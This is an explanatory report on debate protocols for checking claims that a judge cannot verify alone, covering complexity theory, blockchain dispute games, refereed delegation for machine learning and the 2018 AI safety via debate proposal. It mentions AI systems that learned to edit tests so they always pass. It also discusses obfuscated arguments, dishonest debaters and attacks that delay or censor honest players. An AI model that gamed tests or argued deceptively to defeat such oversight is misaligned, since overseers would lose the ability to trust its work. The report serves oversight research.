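# Interactive debate protocols: checking claims that are too large or too hard for the checker

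## The problem, the three roles and what counts as success

An interactive debate protocol is a set of rules for settling a claim that its judge could not check alone. One party, the claimer, asserts an answer and defends it. A second party, the questioner, attacks the answer and chooses where to examine it. The judge, who may be a person or a simple program, looks at the small part of the argument on which the two end up disagreeing and decides who wins. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, have studied games of this form since the 1970s. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using such games to train AI systems. Debate has since become one of the main candidates for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

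### Why a judge may be unable to check

Some claims are too long for the checker. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Any passage may matter (companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas), and only a person can judge whether a passage is right, so an expert would have to read the whole contract to produce one training label.

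Other claims are too hard for the checker to judge. The running example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many choices with several defensible options. It also has to follow rules that nobody writes into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. An expert with access to the whole output could still miss a fault. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the system is more capable than any person, people may be unable to judge even the justification it offers for its answer.

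Experimenters sometimes withhold material from the judge on purpose. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes judges who decide questions about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they have not read, while the debaters have the story and can quote from it. Researchers call this an information gap, as opposed to an ability gap, where the judge has the material but is less capable than the debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) adds a gap in tools. In its experiment on school mathematics problems, some of the debaters have a calculator and the judge has none. The type of gap matters when interpreting results, because an information gap can close as soon as a debater quotes the right passage, while an ability gap may remain after the judge has seen everything.

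This problem does not arise when a program can do the checking. If the claimer writes the claim as a formal proof, a proof checker goes through every line, and an opponent can object only that the formal statement might not capture what people meant. Li and colleagues count rewards from checkable proofs, numerical answers and automated tests among the main drivers of recent AI progress. Tests are much weaker than proofs, though. In slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Debate matters for the remaining claims, which depend at some step on a person's judgment or on facts that no program can look up.

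### Claimer, questioner and judge

Papers use different names for the three roles. The claimer is also called the prover, debater A or Alice. The questioner is also called the challenger, critic, estimator, debater B or Bob. The judge is also called the verifier or referee.

In the standard model, both debaters start from the same question and can read every message either has sent. The claimer moves first by stating an answer. In many protocols, the claimer then offers a decomposition, meaning a set of subclaims and a rule that determines the main claim's truth from theirs. The questioner picks one subclaim, the claimer splits it, and so on until a subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide directly. The number of splits needed to reach that subclaim is the depth of the debate. Protocols differ in how much of the debate the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen,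 Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the oversight required by the number of bits the judge has to inspect.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the roles with a hypothetical code review. The claimer has written a large change to a program, and the questioner reviews it. The questioner alleges that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The claimer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The questioner picks one step, a call to a software library, and disputes what the library does. The claimer cites the documentation, and the questioner replies that the production system runs a different version. A human judge can then look up the version number without needing to understand much of the code.

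The payoffs are zero-sum. In the same authors' formal definition, the judge's procedure ends in a number between −1 and 1, which the claimer receives as a reward while the questioner receives its negative. The judge earns nothing and applies the rules or, if human, gives an honest opinion. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, not for honesty, so the protocol must be designed to make honest play the best way to win.

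The name "debate" is also used for a different technique, in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and choose a final answer by agreement or majority vote. These models have no opposed interests, and they usually don't have to convince a weaker party. The aim is a better answer from the group, but if the models share a mistake, a majority vote will produce the wrong answer. In the debate protocols this report covers, the questioner gains by exposing that mistake, even if every other model would have made it.

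### Completeness, soundness and the stand-in for a person

Complexity theory defines success by two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest claimer with a true claim wins, whatever the questioner does. Soundness means that a false claim loses when the questioner plays honestly and well, whatever the claimer does. When the protocol involves chance, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the judge to accept true claims with a probability above one half and false ones with a probability below one half, with a fixed gap between the two. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict then makes errors as rare as desired. Neither guarantee covers a debate between two dishonest players, or one in which the honest player is incompetent.

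Both guarantees need a definition of "true" that covers claims only people can assess. The theory uses a human-judgment oracle, a mathematical stand-in for a person that answers any small yes-or-no question in a single step. The parties can query the oracle but cannot look inside it. In some versions its answers are partly random, to reflect the fuzziness of human judgment. A claim counts as true if the full argument, with the oracle consulted wherever a judgment is needed, comes out in its favour. The theorems therefore guarantee agreement with a very long and careful exercise of human judgment. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of small question, the protocol will reproduce the error, which is why Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the assumptions that a debate-based safety argument needs.

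In training, only the judge's queries go to a human rater. The debaters predict what a person would say, using what they learned in earlier training. Each debate therefore needs one human label per judge query.

The oracle is also the reason for having a second debater. Complexity theory has very powerful results on interactive proofs, in which a single untrusted prover convinces a weak checker. But those methods need a precise description of the computation, in effect its code, and nobody can write out the code of human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the central theorems become false once the computation can consult a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*, crediting it to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, a checker with only one prover has to verify them all,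 whereas a second debater can point the checker to a wrong answer.

Guarantees also differ in strength. A dominant strategy, as the debate papers use the term, wins against every opponent, so a player can choose it in advance. A Stackelberg equilibrium applies to a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who knows the leader's move always wins, although no move beats all the others. For soundness, a dominant-strategy guarantee means that the questioner has a single strategy that beats every dishonest claimer. A Stackelberg guarantee means only that for each dishonest claimer the questioner has some strategy that beats it, perhaps a different one each time. The proof for the 2025 prover-estimator protocol, for instance, constructs the questioner by repeatedly playing the claimer against itself, which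 is possible only once the claimer's strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues, whose own protocol has dominant strategies, expect training toward such strategies to be much more stable. That seems plausible, since a dominant strategy stays the same when the opponent changes, but their theorems do not cover this prediction about training.

Experiments measure averages because they cannot test a guarantee against every possible opponent. The usual measure is how often the judge reaches the right answer, compared with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that accuracy can mislead. A judge who believed whatever a model chose to argue would provide no oversight but would still score well, because current models mostly choose the right side (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on their school mathematics problems).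 They prefer to measure how much better a model does with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge assigns probability 0.8 to the model's answer in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. This difference is the model's incentive to be truthful, so it is closer to what training needs.

### A claim with 1,024 parts

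Suppose a claim is true only if all 1,024 of its small subclaims are true, and exactly one of them is false. The claimer splits the claim into two, asserting that the first 512 subclaims hold and that the last 512 do too. Each half splits the same way. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten levels of splitting reach single subclaims, the leaves of the tree, which the judge can decide one at a time.

A judge without help has to read all 1,024 leaves to be sure, but with a questioner who knows where the flaw is, the judge needs to check only one. At every split, exactly one half contains the false leaf. The questioner names that half, and the claimer has to go on defending it. After ten choices, the claimer is left defending a single leaf that the judge can see is false. The judge reads eleven bits, ten for the choices and one for the leaf, which matches the general bound of depth plus one that Brown-Cohen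 and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

If the questioner instead chooses at random, each choice is right with probability one half, so the path reaches the false leaf with probability 1/1,024. Finding it with 99% probability would take about 4,700 independent random paths, which is more work than reading everything. Li and colleagues state the general rule that a well-chosen random descent catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where d is the depth and ρ measures how sensitive the verdict at each split is to errors in the subclaims. For "both halves are true", ρ is 2. For a single split into n subclaims that must all be true, ρ is n, because one false subclaim can overturn the verdict and a random choice finds it with probability only 1/n.

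The last column below assumes a questioner between these extremes, who recognises the bad half nine times in ten at each split.

| Depth | Leaves | Choices by an informed questioner | Success of one random path | Success at 90% per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% |

The large saving depends entirely on the assumption that the questioner can find the flaw, because debate moves the search from the judge to the questioner. A fast machine that predicts human answers well might be able to examine 1,024 leaves itself, but it could not examine every leaf of a much larger tree. Some arguments for false claims, called obfuscated arguments, have flaws that neither side can find with feasible effort. Li and colleagues observe that the original 2018 theorem requires the questioner to identify the flawed subclaim directly,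 which is a serious obstacle unless both debaters have enormous computing power. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection that debate assumes the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The second assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which is not guaranteed in a particular case.

An honest claimer can also lose in this example. The questioner may steer toward any of the 1,024 leaf subclaims, so the claimer must be able to defend all of them. If a human judge misjudges 1% of small questions, about ten of the true subclaims would look false, and a questioner who could guess which ones would defeat a true claim.

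### Earlier games of the same kind

The rules of this game predate its use in AI. Around 1960 the German logician Paul Lorenzen described dialogue games in which a proponent asserts a formula and an opponent attacks it. The opponent chooses which part of "A and B" the proponent must defend, while the proponent chooses which part of "A or B" to defend. A formula is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way of answering that succeeds whatever the opponent does. The debate over 1,024 subclaims is a game of this type that uses only "and", so the questioner makes all the choices.

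Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer built the same pair of rules into a model of computation in *Alternation* (1981). Their alternating machine accepts at an existential step if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal step only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can decide in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, a class called PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes this as an argument between two players with unlimited computing power before a referee who works in polynomial time and reads the whole transcript. Condon and colleagues had already shown that the referee need not read it all. If the players encode their moves suitably, a referee who tosses a small number of coins and reads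 a constant number of bits can always accept true claims and reject false ones at least two times in three. This works for every problem in PSPACE.

Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*, studied referees who talk to each player in private. According to the summary in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004), polynomially many private turns let the referee decide every problem solvable in exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE. If each player has only one turn and both take it at the same time, the class is PSPACE again. How much a judge can learn from a debate therefore depends partly on what each debater knows of the other's moves. The players in all these games have unlimited computing power, and the theorems do not settle what happens when the honest side has limited computing power.

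## Checking a long computation: one claimer under random questions, or two rivals before a referee

The games of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer need two opposed players. For many computations, a judge can instead put random questions to a single claimer. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined this arrangement in the 1980s and named it an interactive proof. The claimer has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge works in polynomial time but can toss coins that the claimer cannot predict. Completeness and soundness must both hold with high probability, and soundness must hold without an opponent to point out the flaw.

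In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. A single claimer under random questions can therefore settle everything that two all-powerful players can settle in an alternating game of polynomial length. One half of the proof is fairly easy, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all the coin tosses and replies one at a time and compute how well the best possible claimer would do. The other half uses the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had devised shortly before.

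### Sumcheck with two variables

Sumcheck lets a claimer prove the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Take g(a,b) = a + 2ab. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. Four values are easy to add, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion. All arithmetic here is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and 20 is the same number as 3.

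The claimer states the total, 4, and then sends the sum with the first variable left open, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X. The judge checks that this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, then draws a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, where the line's value is 20, or 3 modulo 17. The claimer must now defend the smaller claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 3. It sends the line 5 + 10Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to 3 modulo 17, as required. The judge draws 7, where this line's value is 75, or 7 modulo 17. Finally, the judge directly evaluates g once, at (5,7), gets 7 as well, and accepts.

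Suppose the claimer says the total is 6. It cannot send 4X, because the values at 0 and 1 do not add up to 6, so it must send another line, such as 6X. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at 0. Unless the judge draws 0, the claimer must defend another false statement in the next round.

| Step | True total, 4 | False total, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Line the claimer sends | 4X | 6X |
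| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Its value at the random point 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Next line the claimer sends | 5 + 10Y | 5 + 3Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Its value at the random point 7 | 7 | 9 |
| The judge's own value of g(5,7) | 7, accept | 7, reject |

A cheating claimer has a 1/17 chance of escaping in the first round and, if that fails, another 1/17 chance in the second, for a total of 33/289, or about 11%. In general, the chance is at most nd/p for n variables, degree at most d in each variable, and arithmetic modulo the prime p. With 30 variables, degree one and a prime near 2⁶¹, it is below one in 10¹⁶. The judge then makes 30 short checks and evaluates the polynomial once, while the honest claimer still has to compute the whole sum. The judge must reveal each random point only after the claimer has committed to a line, because a claimer who knew the point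 in advance could choose a false line that passes through the right value there.

Lund and colleagues got from sums to logic by writing formulas as polynomials, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "A and B" becomes A times B and "not A" becomes 1 − A. Summing the polynomial over all inputs then gives the number of assignments that make the formula true. Shamir extended the method to formulas with alternating "for every" and "there is", which describe exactly the two-player games. The main difficulty was keeping the degree low, since each "for every" multiplies two polynomials.

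### Why human judgments do not fit

At the end of sumcheck the judge evaluates g at (5,7), which is not one of the four original inputs. Suppose someone changes g(1,1) from 3 to 4 but leaves the other three original values unchanged. The formula gains a term ab, which changes its value at 256 of the 289 possible points, including (5,7), where it goes from 7 to 8. Checking one of the 289 points at random will therefore probably reveal the error.

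Human answers don't come from such a formula. The human-judgment oracle takes its questions as strings of zeros and ones. A person can say whether a given contract clause is ambiguous, but nobody can answer a question whose first bit is 5. A polynomial could still match the person's answer to every valid question, but its value at a point like (5,7) would depend on all those answers, so the judge would have to collect them all first. Li and colleagues mention single-claimer proofs for black boxes with low-degree algebraic structure, though there is no obvious reason to expect human judgment to have it. They also mention single-claimer proofs for computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers.

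### Two rivals, at least one of them honest

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum took a different approach, which they called refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer gives the same computation to two or more providers. If they all return the same output, the client accepts it. If not, a judge, who may be the client, has to find out who is wrong without redoing the computation. Refereed delegation gives the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

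*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea and explains the observation behind it. If two parties start a computation in the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a step that both begin in the same state and end in different states. The judge can find that step by bisection. Suppose the computation has 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion. The judge asks both parties for the state at the halfway point. A full state can be very large, so each party sends a hash, a short fingerprint for which nobody can feasibly find a second matching state. If the hashes match, the judge searches the second half next, and if they differ, the first half. Either way, the parties agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about the state at its end. After thirty rounds only one step remains, and the judge executes it to see whose result is right.

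In the example with 1,024 subclaims, debate worked only if the questioner knew where the flaw was. Here a questioner who has run the computation can find a disputed step by comparing states. The honest side must run the program and store or recompute some intermediate states. A liar can make up any states it likes but cannot hide the flaw, so obfuscated arguments are not a problem in this kind of dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same bisection as a warm-up for doubly-efficient debate, in which some steps of the computation are human judgments.

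### Dispute games on blockchains

The largest use of bisection so far is in financial systems. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger on which computing is expensive because thousands of computers repeat every transaction. Arbitrum and Optimism are "optimistic rollups", systems that execute transactions elsewhere and post only the claimed result to Ethereum, which accepts it unless somebody objects before a deadline. If Ethereum accepted a false result, an attacker could withdraw other people's money. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, report that the three largest rollups held more than $30 billion in February 2025.

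*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the game that Arbitrum deployed in 2020, in which a small program on Ethereum acts as the judge. The claimer posts a result and a deposit, and a questioner who disagrees posts a deposit too. The claimer then posts the state at the midpoint of the computation, and the questioner picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left, which the claimer must prove to the judge. Each side has a chess clock that runs during its turns, and a side loses if its clock runs out, so a liar can't avoid defeat by never answering.

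An honest party needs several hours to make all its moves, but an attacker may be able to delay it by keeping its transactions off Ethereum, which the rollup designers call censorship. They assume that nobody could do this for more than about a week before Ethereum's users noticed and agreed to split off from the attacker's version of the chain. Each clock in Arbitrum's game therefore had to allow a week plus a few hours, and a single game could take twice that.

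Each game had a time limit, but a whole dispute could last much longer. Arbitrum allowed each party to play only one game at a time, and Alvarez and colleagues show how an attacker with N accounts could exploit this. One account backs a false result and the other N − 1 back the true one. The attacker arranges for the first account to play the others before it faces an honest party, and the others lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. This causes a delay of about 2N clock periods, so ten accounts could freeze withdrawals for about twenty weeks at the cost of ten deposits. To guard against this, Arbitrum let only a fixed list of parties take part.

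BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, replaced this game on Arbitrum's two main chains on 12 February 2025, Arbitrum reports. A claimer must now commit to the hashes of all the intermediate states, not just the last. There is then only one correct way to split a correct claim, so any honest party can make the next move in its defence, no matter who posted it. A confederate who backs the true result and then goes silent no longer does any harm. Timers are assigned to claims instead of people, and each runs while its claim has no rival. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the dispute ends within two clock periods, however many false claims the attacker posts.

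Hashing every state takes the honest side a lot of computation, so Alvarez and colleagues divide a computation of 2⁵⁵ steps into 2³⁰ blocks of 2²⁵ steps each. The two sides play the game first over the blocks and then inside the disputed block. The implementation uses three such levels. The honest side also has to answer every false claim, so its fees grow in proportion to the number of false claims.

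Cartesi, another rollup, runs a knockout tournament instead, in which the honest side's fees grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims. But the tournament takes longer as more claims enter. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that against eight false claims, the worst case is at least five weeks for Cartesi and two for BoLD. They are from Offchain Labs, which developed both Arbitrum and BoLD, and they had to add Arbitrum's clocks to Cartesi's game because Cartesi's designers had not modelled censorship. The trade-off between time and fees still seems real.

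The table gives the rules published by Arbitrum and in Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. ETH is Ethereum's currency. Arbitrum describes its deposit amounts as recommendations, and Optimism's figures are defaults that an individual chain can change.

| | Arbitrum with BoLD | Optimism, standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Time to play | 7 days to object, then up to 7 days for the dispute | 3.5 days on each side's clock, plus extensions |
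| Further waiting | None once the result stands | 3.5 days after the game ends; withdrawals also wait 7 days from the user's proof |
| Size of a dispute | Up to 2⁶⁹ possible points of disagreement, on three levels | A tree 73 levels deep |
| Deposits | 3,600 ETH to post a result, 555 and 79 ETH for the finer levels | 0.08 ETH at the top, rising about 9.5% per level to 60 ETH at the bottom |
| Who may play | Anyone | On new chains, one proposer and one challenger role |

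Deposits are meant to make delay expensive. Arbitrum starts by assuming a bank run, in which all users try to withdraw at once. Its bridge held about $3.4 billion in October 2024, and delaying all of it for a week would cost users $3.27 million at 5% interest, so whoever causes the delay should stand to lose more than that. Arbitrum set the deposits so that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the honest side spends. A ratio of 1,000 would be safer, but opening a challenge would then require a deposit of a million ETH.

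Large deposits also burden the honest side. Under Optimism's settings, a game played to the bottom ties up about 691 ETH, roughly half from each side. The honest player gets its share back, along with the loser's deposits, but only after the game ends and the waiting periods pass. Arbitrum addresses this with a pool that lets many small holders contribute without having to trust one another.

Checking costs money, so if false claims never appear, each checker is tempted to leave the work to others. According to research by Offchain Labs that Arbitrum cites, when checking is unpaid, the only stable outcome is one in which people check some of the time instead of each settling on a fixed choice. Because refereed delegation promises safety only if at least one honest party is watching, that party needs an incentive to watch.

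### How a deadline can defeat the honest side

The honest party always wins the mathematical game, but when moves are timed, it can have the right answer and still lose by moving too late. Optimism's dispute game once had this flaw. Claims at alternate levels belong to the same side, and each claim inherits the clock of the claim two levels above it. *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes*, an article by the security auditing firm Hacken, reports that an attacker could have posted a false result, waited for an honest party to counter it, and attacked the counterclaim in the last second of the window. It would then have been too late to post a new objection to the false result, so the program would have found no objection standing and accepted it. The same trick could have blocked a true result. Auditors and researchers found the flaw before anyone used it.

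Optimism's official specification, *Fault Dispute Game*, gives a milder reason for the repair. An attacker could post stray claims to recover a deposit, and an honest player who countered one had to take over the attacker's nearly exhausted clock. According to the specification, such claims send deposits to the wrong people but do not change who wins the game. Hacken treats the danger as critical, but also mentions that someone could still have countered the attacker's last move, and does not explain why that would not have saved the honest objection. So it is uncertain how close a false result came to winning.

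The repair addresses both versions. If a move would leave the other side with less than three hours, the program tops up that side's clock to three hours. It allows six hours when the players switch from whole blocks to single instructions, because they have to generate a new record of the computation. It allows 27 hours before the final single-step check, in case a player has to upload a large piece of data. The extensions cannot delay the end forever, since the tree has only 73 levels.

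Rushing can also hurt honest players. Only the first successful challenger earns the reward, so challengers used to move before Ethereum had finalised its latest blocks. Hacken describes how Ethereum could then rearrange those blocks and put a valid claim where the invalid one had been. The honest challenge would apply to the valid claim, and the challenger would lose its deposit. Optimism's program now requires each move to state which claim it disputes.

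An attacker with enough money could also try to buy the honest side's time. Whoever assembles an Ethereum block decides which transactions go in, and an attacker can pay that person to leave out the honest party's move. Berger and colleagues work out who wins such a bidding war. The defender needs to get N moves into T blocks and has a budget D. It offers D/N for each move. To stop it, the attacker has to match that offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks, so it needs at least

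A = (T − N + 1) · D / N.

With that much money the attacker is certain to win, because it blocks every offer up to D/N and the defender cannot afford N offers that are each above D/N.

A BoLD dispute gives the defender about 50,000 blocks in which to make at most 60 moves, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held, the defender needs $12 million. If the deadline were one day instead of seven, the defender would have only 7,200 blocks and, by the same formula, would need $84 million.

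Berger and colleagues make some assumptions that favour the attacker, such as letting the attacker see each offer before replying. About 2% of block builders run default software that an attacker can outbid only by filling the whole block, and counting them lowers the $12 million to $5.6 million. But the model leaves out attackers who start several disputes at once. BoLD permits this, and the defender would have to make more moves in response. Three of the paper's four authors work at Offchain Labs.

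### Refereed delegation for machine learning

Verde applies the same method to training and running neural networks. A customer who rents computing power to train a model cannot easily tell whether the provider did the full training or inserted a hidden flaw. Verde needs two providers, at least one of them honest. With a cryptographic proof, a single provider can show that it ran the program correctly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a network of 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

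A dispute has two phases, and the first narrows the disagreement to a single training step. During training, each provider saves and hashes checkpoints, which record the model's parameters and the state of the training algorithm. The judge compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first interval in which they diverge. Both providers rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until the interval is one step. With 20 checkpoints per level, the reruns come to less than 6% of the original training. With 100, they come to about 1%, but storage for a model of eight billion parameters grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

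In the second phase, the judge narrows the dispute to a single operation within that training step. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, that pass results to one another. The providers send hashes of all the operations in a fixed order, and the judge finds the first one that differs. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the judge checks the customer's specification. If they disagree about the operation's input, the judge traces the input to an earlier result on which both had agreed. The judge has to run the operation only if they disagree about its output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

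All this assumes that two honest providers get exactly the same result, and on ordinary hardware they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different graphics processors add in different orders, so an honest provider could appear to be cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of operations. It made training a model of one billion parameters 67% slower on a large processor and 374% slower on a small one. The library supports only one number format and one processor per provider, while large models train on thousands of processors. Even so, two providers running the slower code together use less than ten times the processor time of the original computation.

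The guarantee fails if every provider lies, and Arun and colleagues warn that providers may share a fault without colluding, for instance by renting from the same data centre. Arun and colleagues could repair the arithmetic because there is a correct order of additions to agree on, but two honest experts who judge the same contract clause differently have no such standard. Refereed delegation in this form therefore covers computations that give the same result every time, and long arguments that rest on human judgment need other protocols.

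### A person questioning a language model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, return to a single claimer, with a person as the judge. For example, a conference organiser might need to check a language model's claim that the schedule has no conflicts, without seeing how the model works or having a second model to argue the other side. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's definition assumes that the judge carries out every check correctly, but Zhang and colleagues allow the person to make mistakes and the honest model to answer badly. They keep the model fixed, whereas other researchers have used the same two roles to train models.

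The claim stays fixed during the review, which lasts at most T rounds. In each round, the person asks for a detail, the model supplies it, and the person checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each passed check raises an evidence value that starts at 1, and the person accepts the claim once this value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that the person will tolerate. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

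How much a passed check counts depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. If the claim is false, the evidence cannot rise on average. It grows by the factor 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise falls to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not rise on average has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So whatever the model does, and however it adapts its answers, it gets a false claim accepted with probability at most δ.

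For a true claim, the guarantee is a minimum chance of acceptance. If a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer, each round succeeds with probability at least a times c, and the chance of acceptance is at least the product of these lower bounds over all the rounds needed. More rounds protect better against false claims but give a true claim more chances to be rejected.

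Zhang and colleagues work through a case that suits the method. The model claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. The person can check this without multiplying A and B, using a test due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. In each test, the person draws a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. A wrong C passes at most half the time. Suppose the person does each test correctly about 99% of the time and δ is 5%, so the evidence has to reach 20. The evidence is about 15 after four passes and about 31 after five. The person then accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 3.3% and a true one with a probability of at least 91%.

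Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but if the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, the bound on the probability of accepting a false claim is 6.2%, which misses the target. This comparison depends on assumptions about how hard each task is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets.

The schedule is much harder to check. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and then draws one at random each round. If there are 100 requirements and only one is violated, each draw picks it with probability 1/100. With c at 0.9 and δ at 5%, the review needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the violation at most 1% of the time. Because the person may make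 a mistake in any of the 332 rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true schedule is also practically zero. The matrix test works because the algebra spreads an error out, as in sumcheck, but nothing spreads a violation across a list of separate requirements.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgments. The values of q and c must hold however the conversation goes, even if the model words accurate answers to make the person's check harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate measured in a group of people would not establish c. Follow-up questions the person improvises count as evidence only if the person mixes them with random checks at a rate fixed beforehand.

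Nobody has yet measured these numbers for people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model takes the person's place and may accept, reject or challenge. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the weaker Haiku 4.5 judged. Of the answers Haiku accepted without any revision, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases. But on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the true ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, with Gemini accepting 37% of the false initial answers unchanged and 74% of the true ones. The judging models drew no random checks and kept no count of evidence, so the theorem's bound does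 not apply to these runs.

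## The 2018 proposal to train AI systems by debate, and its image experiments

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a person has to come up with the right checks alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have a second AI system come up with the checks instead, and use the person's verdict to train both AI systems.

The two debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. That person might be told, for example, to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, with one neural network playing both sides, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn Go. Each debater is the claimer for its own answer and the questioner for the other's. The debaters choose their own answers,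 so both may give the same one, and neither has to lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali, which the judge leans toward because it is warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. If the first debater had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because Bali had already beaten its original answer.

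A debate follows one path through the tree of possible points and counterpoints. If both sides play well, neither could have done better on another branch, so the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

In the 2018 proposal, a second model learns to predict people's verdicts and judges most of the debates, which saves human time. Once training is over, the system states its answer without a debate. A debater may answer that the question is too hard, but it must then defend that answer against an opponent that tries to show otherwise.

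### The bet on honesty

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies gives its opponent an easy win, so both debaters do best by being honest. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also hope that debaters trained by self-play will learn honest strategies and keep using them, and that systems trained by debate will be about as capable as those trained without it.

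Much of their paper is about how debate could go wrong. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so if the judge believes a false opening statement, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. In theory, debate works above some level of judging ability, but Irving and colleagues do not know whether people reach it. They suggest majority votes, better instructions, practice, and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly. They also worry that many real judgments weigh several lines of evidence, while a debate pursues only one. A debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence combine in a way as simple as addition, but it may not work otherwise.

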